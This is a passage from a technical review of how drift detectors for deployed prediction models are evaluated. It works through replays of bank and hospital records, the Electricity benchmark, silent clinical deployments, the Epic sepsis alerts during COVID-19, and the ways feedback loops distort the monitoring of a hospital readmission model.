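The size of each regression depends on how much the adjustment had reduced the gap. For one model of law students' results, the adjustment cut the gap from 0.329 to 0.011. The regression undid 60% of that reduction, which raised the gap to 0.20, and the alarm followed. For a model of school students' results, the gap fell from 0.212 to 0.010 and rose back to only 0.13, too little to trigger an alarm in the time allowed. All five detected regressions came from the same law-school data. Narla therefore treats the results as describing the monitor's behaviour, not as evidence about which models are likely to become unfair in use.

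### How the injected change decides which detector wins

The ranking of KS and MMD can change from one experiment to the next. Pullu and colleagues ran both methods on the retail data and on generated streams in which the labelling rule changed but the distribution of each input did not. The table compares their results on two families of these streams with the results of Singh and of Rabanser and colleagues.

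| Injected change | KS on each input | MMD on whole records |
|---|---|---|
| Census ages rise by 20 years | Alarm on 90% of drift days | Alarm on 0% |
| New labelling rule, with labels included in the test | 0% of streams detected | 100% |
| Mixed changes to images, 1,000 images | 54% of shifts detected | 55% |

A buyer would choose KS from the census result alone but MMD from the labelling result alone. An average over all three would reflect the researchers' mix of changes more than the performance of either method. ABCD(X) illustrates the same problem within a single framework, since it would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark containing only permutations.

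Injected drift is safer to use if the hospital bases the changes on its own history and plans. It could convert the creatinine units, add records that resemble the hip unit's patients, and imitate the heart-failure programme by changing the recorded outcome of 12 correctly flagged patients a month from readmitted to not readmitted. Each change needs testing at several sizes, because at a single size every detector can succeed or every detector can fail.

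The hospital should also keep the records in chronological order and release each label only after 30 days. Natural drift will set off some alarms, so the hospital should run every test with and without the injected change and count only the alarms that the change adds. Starting the change in different months would show whether a winter peak hides it.

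## Replays of historical records

The hospital could replay its records by fitting its readmission model to discharges from 2018 to 2020, then running the model and a detector through 2021 to 2025 in time order, releasing each outcome 30 days after discharge. The changes and their timing come from the hospital's own history, including winter peaks, new wards and faulty data feeds.

### What a replay can measure

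A replay shows how many alarms a detector would have raised and how much a fixed model's performance would have varied. It can't measure recall, because historical records don't list the drifts that occurred.

The hospital can still check each alarm against its three-percentage-point tolerance for harmful drift, but it needs long stretches of data to do so. With 200 discharges a month and a stable 10% error rate, a rise of three points occurs by chance in about one month in ten, but almost never in a six-month average.

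Many researchers instead retrain a model after each alarm and infer from its accuracy that detection succeeded. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this inference a logical fallacy.

Shuffling records can show whether their order matters. *OEBench* tested continually learning models on two real datasets, in the original order and after shuffling. The models' error fell steadily on the shuffled records but had sudden spikes on the originals. This suggests that the original datasets contain drift, but it does not show exactly when each drift began.

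The replayed model also has no effect on events. If it flags a patient whom nobody phoned in 2022, the record shows what happened without a call, but not whether a call would have prevented a readmission. If nurses were already using an older model, the recorded outcomes include the effects of their calls. A replay can therefore estimate a model's errors, but not the harm that monitoring would have avoided.

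### A bank's delays

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues replayed 1,093,587 transactions from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The records cover 5.6 years, and the model classifies each transaction as accepted or refused.

The bank faces two delays. It typically gets the label for a transaction after 10 days, and a new model takes another 28 days to go into use because staff have to test and validate it. The replay included both:

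1. Train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the first 400,000 transactions.
2. Run it over the remaining 694,000 or so, with a drift detector watching.
3. After an alarm, train a new model on the latest 400,000 transactions.
4. Keep using the old model for 38 days, then switch to the new one.

The researchers compared 15 detectors with retraining at fixed intervals and with never retraining. They scored each approach by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect predictions of both kinds:

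MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect non-flags. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. If the hospital's model catches 26 of 40 readmissions and wrongly flags 6 of the other 160 patients, it scores 0.67.

The best approach without delays used a Page-Hinkley detector and scored 0.5909. With delays, the best approach used HDDM_W and scored 0.5871, a drop of 0.0038, or 0.6%. The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this drop corresponds to roughly 1,100.

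The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure. It reports that ignoring delays overestimates detectors' "ability to mitigate performance drift" by up to 39.86%, without defining the percentage. The figure makes sense if it refers to the gain over never retraining. If b is the score of a model that is never retrained, then

(0.5909 − b)/(0.5871 − b) = 1.3986

which gives b = 0.5776. This fits the paper's chart of results, where the scores start near 0.578. The gain from retraining would then be 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them. The first is 40% larger than the second, or, put the other way, the delays removed 29% of the gain. Both percentages look large because the gain itself is small.

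In runs without delays, the researchers compared the bank's settings for the random forest with settings they chose through time-ordered tests on the training data. The new settings raised the score by about 0.02, more than twice the gain from retraining with delays.

The best scores are also somewhat too high, because each is the highest score from more than 100 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tested on the same records. A bank that had to choose one combination in advance would probably do slightly worse.

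Detectors saved some retraining. With delays, HDDM_W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. But the researchers made detectors of this kind wait for each new model before raising another alarm. At the bank's average volume, the test period lasted about 1,300 days, enough for only about 34 waits of 38 days. HDDM_W must therefore have raised an alarm soon after almost every new model arrived, much like a fixed schedule that retrains about every 40 days. Fixed intervals worked best for a bank that can validate only one or two models a year.

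The best method also depended on the length of the deployment delay. The researchers tuned the methods for a 28-day delay, then halved or doubled it. Only fixed intervals, HDDM_W and a test that measures the distance between distributions still had settings among the best at both new delays. A bank that speeds up its validation should therefore repeat the comparison.

The researchers tested a model they had built, with the bank's guidance, to resemble its production model, which was too sensitive to share. The results therefore show how retraining schedules would have performed on the bank's data, not how its system performed in use. The labels are decisions to accept or refuse, so they would also reflect any influence the production model had on staff.

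### When late retraining doesn't help

Simonetto and colleagues also replayed Electricity, a public dataset of 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The model predicts whether the price will go up or down. With the bank's delays, no retraining schedule, not even every 10 days, beat the original model trained on the first year of data.

When labels arrived one day late and new models took nine days to deploy, error-based detectors did best among schedules with 12 or more retrainings. Schedules with fewer retrainings did worse than never retraining. Without delays, retraining improved the score much more. The same detector could therefore look valuable or useless on the same records, depending on how quickly a new model could be deployed.

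### Why Electricity rewards frequent alarms

Electricity is one of the most popular datasets for testing detectors, but frequent restarts can raise a model's accuracy on it even without real detection. Its label shows whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. A price that is above average at 2:00 is usually still above average at 2:30, so neighbouring labels tend to be the same.

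Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that consecutive labels in the dataset are strongly dependent. Always predicting "down", the more common label, is right 58% of the time. Repeating the previous label ignores prices and demand but is right 85% of the time. If the labels were independent, this rule would be right only 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time.

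Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, a simple model discards its earlier data and predicts whichever label has been most common since. If the detector never raises an alarm, the model always predicts "down" and reaches 58% accuracy. If it raises one after every record, the model repeats the latest label and reaches 85%. More random alarms therefore mean higher accuracy. If the labels were independent, an alarm after every record would instead reduce accuracy from 58% to 51%.

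*Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) lists the published accuracies of 16 methods on the Electricity dataset. Only six methods were more accurate than repeating the previous label, and one of those six results came from only part of the data.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the same effect with naive Bayes, a simple statistical model. They compared resetting the model after alarms with resetting it automatically every 60 records. The table shows accuracy on Electricity and on the insect recordings with abrupt temperature changes. Shuffling had left neighbouring labels in the insect recordings unrelated.

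| Method | Electricity | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous label | 84.8% | 25.0% |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 records | 86.3% | 54.2% |
| Naive Bayes, reset after DDM alarms | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| Naive Bayes, reset after ADWIN alarms | 82.3% | 63.2% |

On Electricity, both detectors improved on a model that was never reset, but automatic resets did better, so the detectors' gains alone don't show that they detected drift successfully. On the insect data, automatic resets gained almost nothing, while the detectors added 8 to 10 percentage points. Detectors can therefore help when drift is abrupt and the model can't benefit from repeating recent labels.

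Bifet and colleagues propose a score that makes this problem visible. If p is a model's accuracy and q is the accuracy of repeating the previous label, then

κ⁺ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model only as accurate as repetition scores 0. Naive Bayes with DDM scores (0.824 − 0.848)/(1 − 0.848) = −0.16 on Electricity, so a buyer could see from the negative score that repetition did better.

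Updating a model improves its accuracy less when the updates are further apart. An adaptive random forest, which replaces trees that stop working well, was right 88.3% of the time on Electricity when it learned from every record immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues updated it only every 50 records, or about once a day, its accuracy fell to 81.1%. This may also explain why late retraining didn't help in the replay by Simonetto and colleagues, where retrained models arrived 38 days late and so hadn't learned from the latest labels.

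Researchers still use the Electricity dataset with immediate labels. *AIBL* (2026), which tests a learning method based on stored examples, reveals each label before the next prediction. It avoids the common error of reporting how quickly a method recovers from drift on a dataset that doesn't mark when drift occurs.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Some replays include a major change with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. From March 2020, COVID-19 brought an unusual pattern of lung damage, while fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

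The model looks for 14 conditions. The researchers monitored its performance and tested three drift detectors that don't need labels. The first compressed each image into 512 numbers, the second used the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. Each detector used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare old images with new ones.

For the COVID-19 test, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but late. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the detector needed enough images from the new period. When patient numbers fell early in the pandemic, the researchers had to extend the period to collect 500 images.

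The detector correctly signalled a change in patients, but the model's average ranking ability, measured by AUROC across the 14 conditions, barely changed. The researchers rightly conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have drifted. A hospital, however, may care more about whether drift means worse performance.

The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model remained safe. An average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and in the study's tests with artificial changes, scores for single conditions moved more than the averages. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift in such software could hide a real fall in performance.

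One known event also provides little evidence about recall. If a detector catches the only known drift, the calculation used earlier for ten drifts shows with 95% confidence only that its true recall is above 5%. Hospital staff would have noticed the pandemic even without a detector.

The researchers therefore added artificial changes. They took 4,000 images as a reference and, in another 4,000, replaced between 5% and 50% with images from one group of patients. The combined detector picked up the change when they replaced 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. A group's rarity doesn't fully explain the results, because the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were common, than extra outpatients, who were less so.

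Detection depended heavily on the number of images. With 4,000 in each set, the detector found an increase in male patients once the researchers had replaced 40% of the images. With 500, it didn't find even the largest increase. A large hospital group may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, by which time an alarm could be too late to help.

Kore and colleagues also describe a case where monitoring inputs helps even if labels are available. Suppose a hospital checks the model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same proportions as its patients, and the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2% unless the hospital changes its sample. Monitoring patients' sex would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

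### Four years of hospital risk models

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) replayed records from two German hospitals. Hospital M is a community hospital, and Hospital H specialises in heart disease and diabetes. The researchers, some of them from the software company Dedalus HealthCare, tested their own models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. They trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, then ran it, without retraining, on records from 2018 to 2021 at Hospital M and 2019 to 2021 at Hospital H.

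None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUROC from year to year. Calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models at Hospital M, and slightly for the sepsis model at Hospital H. This fits the evidence from US Veterans Affairs hospitals that calibration often gets worse while AUROC stays stable.

At Hospital M, however, the models raised more and more alerts. The figures for sepsis are:

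| Hospital M, sepsis | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 96.3% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model raised alerts for 53 more patients per 1,000. The number of alerts for each patient with sepsis rose from about 7 to 10. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably happened because patients' records were getting longer. At Hospital H, records also grew longer but alert rates stayed about the same, so a hospital can't assume that another hospital's experience applies to its own models.

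The researchers concluded that these changes didn't reduce the models' clinical usefulness. They used decision curve analysis, which counts correct alerts and subtracts p/(1 − p) for each false one, where p is the risk at which the model raises an alert. The sepsis model at Hospital M had a threshold of 2.67%, so about 36 false alerts would cancel out one correct alert. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients would then count only as much as missing 1.5 of the roughly 17 patients with sepsis.

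That exchange rate may be reasonable when a missed case is dangerous and an alert takes seconds to check, but it doesn't account for staff starting to ignore alerts when there are too many. The hospital would therefore need to track its alert rate as well as AUROC and clinical benefit.

Two choices limit what the study can establish about safety. The diagnosis codes for delirium and sepsis don't record when the illness began, so the researchers counted an alert as correct if it came at any time before discharge. An alert that came after doctors had recognised sepsis would therefore count as correct, although it couldn't have helped them act earlier. The researchers also removed earlier years in which staff had recorded too few cases of delirium. This made the training data more reliable, but it removed a real change in labelling that a deployed monitor would have had to handle.

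The researchers describe the study as a simulation on retrospective data and recommend repeating it in live use.

### What the "91%" counts

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four types of model on historical records from 32 datasets, making 128 combinations. They reported some deterioration over time in 91% of the combinations, or about 116. The 91% does not estimate the share of models in use that deteriorate.

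The datasets cover flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in one city. None concerns diagnosis or patients' medical risk. Flights and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and many of these datasets probably change together, so the 128 results are far from independent.

The researchers chose a random date, trained a model on the previous year's data and tested it on later data. They repeated this thousands of times with different dates and different gaps between training and testing. For each test, they divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

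The paper doesn't state how large a rise counted as deterioration. Elsewhere, it treats a model as accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but it doesn't connect this limit to the 91%. The ratio can also rise without any loss of skill in the model. If a stock's price doubles and the model's predictions are still off by the same percentage, the mean squared error quadruples.

On one weather dataset, a linear model stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network worked well for a year and then became much worse. Some models' errors rose and fell with the seasons. These findings support checking each model on its own data, but they don't show how often models in hospitals or banks fail.

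The choice of datasets could have raised or lowered the figure. Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes, which probably made deterioration less common. They also never updated the models, whereas many organisations retrain theirs regularly.

### Losses under real and generated drift

Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, asked whether drift harms models as much in real data as in generated streams. They used five standard generators and five real datasets, including Electricity and records of weather, forest cover and credit cards.

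Real data rarely contain covariate shift or concept drift alone, so the researchers separated them as follows:

1. Use a drift detector to divide the records into periods, and shuffle the records within each period.
2. Train a model on each period to learn how its labels depend on its inputs.
3. To create covariate shift, change the period that supplies the inputs but keep the same labelling model.
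4. To create concept drift, keep the inputs but label them with the model from another period.

Models supplied some of the labels, so the experiment isn't a pure replay. In two of the datasets, the natural concept drift was too weak to use, so the researchers reversed some labels instead. They also offered versions of the other three datasets with stronger drift, made by reversing labels.

The researchers trained five types of model on 400 cases each and tested them on 200 new cases with and without drift, repeating this 500 times per dataset. They then counted how often a model scored lower with drift than without it. If drift made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

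Drift lowered scores more often than expected by chance in both generated streams and data based on real records, but the effect was much weaker in the real data. Concept drift did more harm than covariate shift in the generated streams, while covariate shift was slightly more harmful in the real data for every type of model except one. Vaquet and Hinder, summarising the same experiment, describe the increase in error on the real datasets as marginal.

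This is a reason to doubt that drift in a generated stream represents as much harm as drift in practice, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A labelling model can reproduce only the changes it has learned, so it may have smoothed out some real concept drift. With only 400 training cases, the models may also have made so many errors from the start that drift added few more.

Hinder and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping old data in the training set after a drift. They added 200 cases from a different period to the original 400. In generated streams with concept drift, this usually made the model worse. In the real datasets without reversed labels, it improved the model more often than not, because the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from outdated cases.

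The bank's records support this finding. With delays, retraining on the latest 400,000 transactions gave an average score of 0.5857, while retraining on only the latest 50,000 gave 0.5723, below the 0.5776 inferred for never retraining. Even after a correct alarm, retraining could therefore have left the bank worse off if it discarded too much older data.

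## Observation of models in use

Silent deployment tests a model on the live data feed, which a replay of stored records cannot do. Full deployment also shows how staff react to the predictions. But staff who act on the predictions may change the outcomes that the hospital needs for checking the model.

### Silent deployment at a cancer hospital

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes a 77-day silent trial of a model at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model predicts whether a patient with breast or genitourinary cancer will visit the emergency department within 30 days. During the trial it scored live records, but clinicians never saw the scores.

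Each week, the team checked the number of predictions, the average predicted risk and the PSI of the inputs. Once the 30 days had passed, they also checked the share of patients who had visited the emergency department, the Brier score and the AUC (also called AUROC). The system sent an alert if the AUC fell 0.10 below its original value, either overall or for any group defined by sex, race, ethnicity or cancer type. Each group's AUC also had to stay within 20% of the others'. Two consecutive weeks outside these limits would lead to an investigation and possibly retraining.

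In two weeks of May 2022, the number of predictions and the average predicted risk dropped sharply, while PSI spiked. Part of the feed from the hospital's records had failed, so the model was scoring incomplete data. The drop in the number of predictions was enough to reveal the fault, which the data teams soon fixed. George and colleagues think they would probably have missed it if they had monitored only performance, and any effect on the AUC would have appeared a month later.

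The model's AUC averaged 0.76 (confidence interval 0.74–0.77) during the silent deployment, down from 0.80 (0.79–0.80) on the test data. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was well within George and colleagues' limit, and they describe performance as stable. Among Hispanic patients, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.71, right at the limit.

A weekly check on a group this small is very noisy. At the average visit rate, only about 12 of the 170 or so weekly observations of Hispanic patients would have preceded an emergency visit. The standard error of the AUC is then about 0.08, so the AUC would fall 0.10 below its baseline by chance in about one week in ten. Waiting for a second bad week cuts the false alarm rate to about one in 100 but delays the response to a real decline.

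### A year of control charts in Amsterdam

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model meant to help doctors avoid unnecessary blood cultures by predicting whether a culture will find bacteria. The model ran inside the records system of Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022 and scored 3,035 emergency visits. The paper describes this as a real-time evaluation, but it was also a silent deployment because physicians couldn't see the output.

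The researchers tracked three measures of performance, the rates of positive and contaminated cultures, and the rates of hospital admission, intensive care and death. They plotted monthly values of each measure on two control charts, one showing the value itself and the other showing the change from the month before.

Only the admission rate, which fell over the year, gave a signal. The researchers attribute much of the fall to changing COVID-19 practices and suggest that patients may have been less severely ill. The model's AUC averaged 0.78, close to its earlier results, and no performance measure crossed its limits. The researchers left the model unchanged and began preparing a randomised trial of its effect on decisions.

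The lack of a performance signal is weak evidence that the model was stable. With about 34 positive cultures a month, a monthly AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, and the observed values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Control limits at the usual three standard errors would lie near 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUC dropped to 0.70, the monthly estimate would fall below the lower limit in only about one month in ten.

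The charts' limits also came from the year being monitored, so the charts could reveal changes within that year but not differences from the training data. Contaminated cultures made up 10.3% of the total, compared with 6.3% in the training data, yet the contamination chart showed no signal. A hospital that wants to detect such differences needs a reference window from before deployment.

### The gap between stored and live data

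In other silent deployments, models have also done worse on live data than on stored records. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a medical records system, tested 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data. Possible causes include drift, imperfect matching of data fields, and information that exists in the research database but isn't available when the model makes its prediction. The last two can lower performance on the first day, before any drift occurs.

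The size of the gap varies. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report that in their earlier work on delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, average AUROC fell only from 94.8% to 94.2% in live use. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and its performance dropped markedly in the first silent test.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC, precision, recall or similar figures. Far fewer reported checking the model's output against clinicians' findings on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness.

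### The Epic sepsis model during COVID-19

The best-known case of drift in a model that staff were using concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts around the start of the pandemic, with at most one per patient per day. The table gives combined daily figures for the 24 hospitals.

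| Days from first COVID-19 case to start of week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the row for day 21, alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole change. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of those already there.

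At the University of Michigan, nurses noticed the problem and reported that there were too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee, chaired by one of them, made the decision.

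A simple monitor might have raised the alarm earlier. In the combined figures, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% in the week starting on day 14. The number of alerts was a slower signal because the hospitals were emptying, which kept it within its normal range in the week starting on day 7. Michigan's figures may have differed, since the pattern varied between hospitals, especially small ones.

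The two papers don't show whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues say that COVID-19 changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched. Hospitals had also designed their response to these alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert could still have led to the wrong treatment.

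A hospital that bought a model may have no quick response except to switch it off. Davis and colleagues note that licences can prohibit hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a vendor's model.

### What field reports count

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has published one of the more detailed recent accounts of monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 radiology programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these outline organs or process images instead of predicting outcomes, but they depend on data feeds in the same way as a readmission model. The team has monitored them systematically since spring 2024. The paper describes four main incidents:

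| Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of a program that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | Someone had changed the description of the scans, so the system stopped sending them | Staff ran the program on request, then updated the routing rules |
| Weekly runs of a prostate program fell to zero | Changes to the technical architecture | The team retired the program because an alternative was already in use |
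| Staff accepted or rejected far more body-composition results than usual | A new user was handling results by mistake | The team corrected the user and improved the training material |
| A program that outlines arteries failed more and more often | New scanners produced larger images with thinner slices | The system stopped sending those images, and the team developed a new model |

The arterial failures slowed specialists, who took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the program's output, compared with 19 minutes with it. The program also ran for more than an hour on some of the oversized images before failing. The team found the pattern, which individual error reports hadn't revealed, by comparing a year of failures by scanner type. In all four incidents, the first signal was a count of runs, failures or user actions, not a fall in measured accuracy.

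Published accounts of models observed in use are rare. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched MEDLINE, Embase, Scopus and Web of Science for English-language studies of clinical AI after development, up to 28 February 2026. They found 1,214 records (628 after removing duplicates), read 153 papers in full and included 18. Only a few of the 18 observed models in live use. The others included silent deployments, tests of monitoring methods, and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. The review found no trials that tested whether monitoring improves outcomes.

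The search left out preprints, regulators' databases and vendors' documents, so it may have missed some field reports. It covered only clinical AI, so it can't show how many such reports exist in finance or industry.

To judge a monitor from field data, a hospital would need to know how many alarms it raised, how many of them staff confirmed as drift, and how many led to action. Schinkel and colleagues come closest to providing this information. They report a signal on one of eight measures, a probable cause and a decision to change nothing. The accounts from MD Anderson, Michigan and the Mayo Clinic describe real incidents but don't include the number of false alarms, so readers can't calculate precision from them. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish when monitoring has found something.

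### When a successful model seems to fail

In the cases above, the outcomes were either unaffected by the model or not measured. Once staff act on predictions, each readmission they prevent with a phone call makes a correct flag look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this effect, known as feedback, in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

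Suppose the readmission model flags 32 of the hospital's 200 monthly discharges, and 26 of those 32 patients would be readmitted without a phone call. Nurses phone all 32 and prevent half of the 26 readmissions.

| | Without calls | With calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 26 | 13 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 6 | 19 |
| Unflagged patients who return | 14 | 14 |
| Total readmissions | 40 | 27 |
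| Recorded errors | 20 (10%) | 33 (16.5%) |
| Precision of the flags | 81% | 41% |

The model is as good as before, and 13 fewer patients return. But the monitor now counts 33 errors a month, about as many as the real concept drift from the heart-failure programme caused.

Retraining could then do harm. In the new data, patients like those flagged would have a 41% chance of returning, not 81%. If the hospital flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, a retrained model might stop flagging many of them. The nurses would stop calling those patients, and up to 13 more patients a month would return. Davis and colleagues describe this as updating away useful signals.

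Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If nurses became too busy to make the calls, 13 more patients a month would return, recorded errors would fall from 33 to 20, and the monitor would show an improvement. If the nurses instead urged flagged patients to come back at the first sign of trouble, some would return only because of the call, and the hospital would record those flags as correct.

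Silent deployment avoids feedback because nobody acts on the scores. George and colleagues expect that once clinicians see their model's predictions, AUC and similar measures will no longer be enough to monitor it.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold the response from some flagged patients at random. Their outcomes show how often the model would be right if nobody acted on its flags. Comparing them with the other flagged patients also shows how much the calls help, which can't be measured from error rates alone. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (2020) recommends such a randomised comparison as the ideal way to measure a model's benefit, along with a count of alerts to measure the workload.

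The cost falls on the patients who don't get a call. For the invented hospital, it would be:

| Share of flagged patients not phoned | Patients per year | Extra readmissions per year | Margin of error for precision after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 16 | ±12 percentage points |
| 25% | 96 | 39 | ±8 |
| 50% | 192 | 78 | ±6 |

Even with the most expensive option, the hospital would need a year to estimate precision to within six points. Withholding sepsis alerts would be much harder to justify than withholding phone calls.

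In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculate how large such a group should be if the hospital uses it to update the model. A larger group produces a better model, but fewer people get help guided by the score. They prove that with a suitable group size, total costs grow no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N people.

A simple case shows where such a rate can come from. Suppose each person in a holdout group of n costs c, and the cost of the model's remaining errors to everyone else shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When the group is a small part of the population, the total cost is about

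c × n + k × N/√n

where k is a constant. This is lowest when n is proportional to N^(2/3). A population eight times as large then needs a holdout group only four times as large, so the burden is lighter for a national screening programme than for a single hospital.

Another remedy is to model who gets treated. Suppose the nurses reach 24 of the 32 flagged patients, and six of the other eight return to hospital. If those eight are typical, each represents four flagged patients, and the estimated precision without calls is 6 × 4/32 = 75%. This method doesn't require withholding care from anyone. But patients who don't answer the phone may be sicker than the rest, or may already be back in hospital, so the hospital must record whatever influences both treatment and outcome. With only eight patients a month, the estimate is also very uncertain.

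*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can sometimes monitor a model using untreated patients, without estimating each patient's chance of treatment. This works, for example, if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment. It can't work if nurses treat every flagged patient, because that leaves no untreated flagged patients to monitor.

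The monitor that estimates accuracy best may not be the best one to use. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which also uses readmission within 30 days as an example, contrasts the aim of estimating changes in performance with that of minimising patients' exposure to a faulty model. A hospital with the second aim might accept a somewhat biased measure that gave warning months earlier, then investigate before changing anything.

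Diagnostic models are easier to monitor, because later treatment doesn't change what an X-ray showed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images that a model has classed as normal. If they read 200 a month and find no missed disease, they can be 95% confident that the model misses disease in fewer than 1.5% of such images. This takes up radiologists' time, and detecting rare but serious errors would need a much larger sample.

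### Missed drifts and missing comparisons

Field data usually include a drift only if a monitor or a person noticed it. Suppose a hospital's monitor raises five alarms in ten years and staff confirm all five as harmful drift. Its precision is 100%, but its recall could be 100% if those were the only harmful drifts, or 10% if it missed 45 others. Staff reports can't reliably identify the missed drifts. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that people rarely report problems with medical devices. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study for a UK monitoring service, notes that hospitals often depend on such reports, informal feedback and occasional audits.

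The hospital could estimate some of what it misses by auditing periods without alarms. It would choose several such periods at random, collect complete outcomes, correct for the effects of treatment and check whether the error rate had risen beyond its tolerance. Each period would have to last several months, because monthly error rates are too noisy.

Finding more drifts still wouldn't show how much harm monitoring prevents. Measuring that requires comparing patients whose hospital had a monitor with similar patients whose hospital had none. The papers on the Epic model don't compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts. Switching off the alerts may have freed nurses for more urgent work, delayed treatment for some patients with sepsis, or done both. The randomised trial in Amsterdam compares decisions made with and without the model, so it can measure the benefit of the model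 but not the benefit of monitoring it.

A trial of monitoring itself would have to be large. If each hospital had one harmful drift every four years, 20 hospitals would have about five in a year. With monitors at half of the hospitals, each group would have only two or three, far too few to measure a difference in harm to patients.

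## What practitioners report and what regulators require

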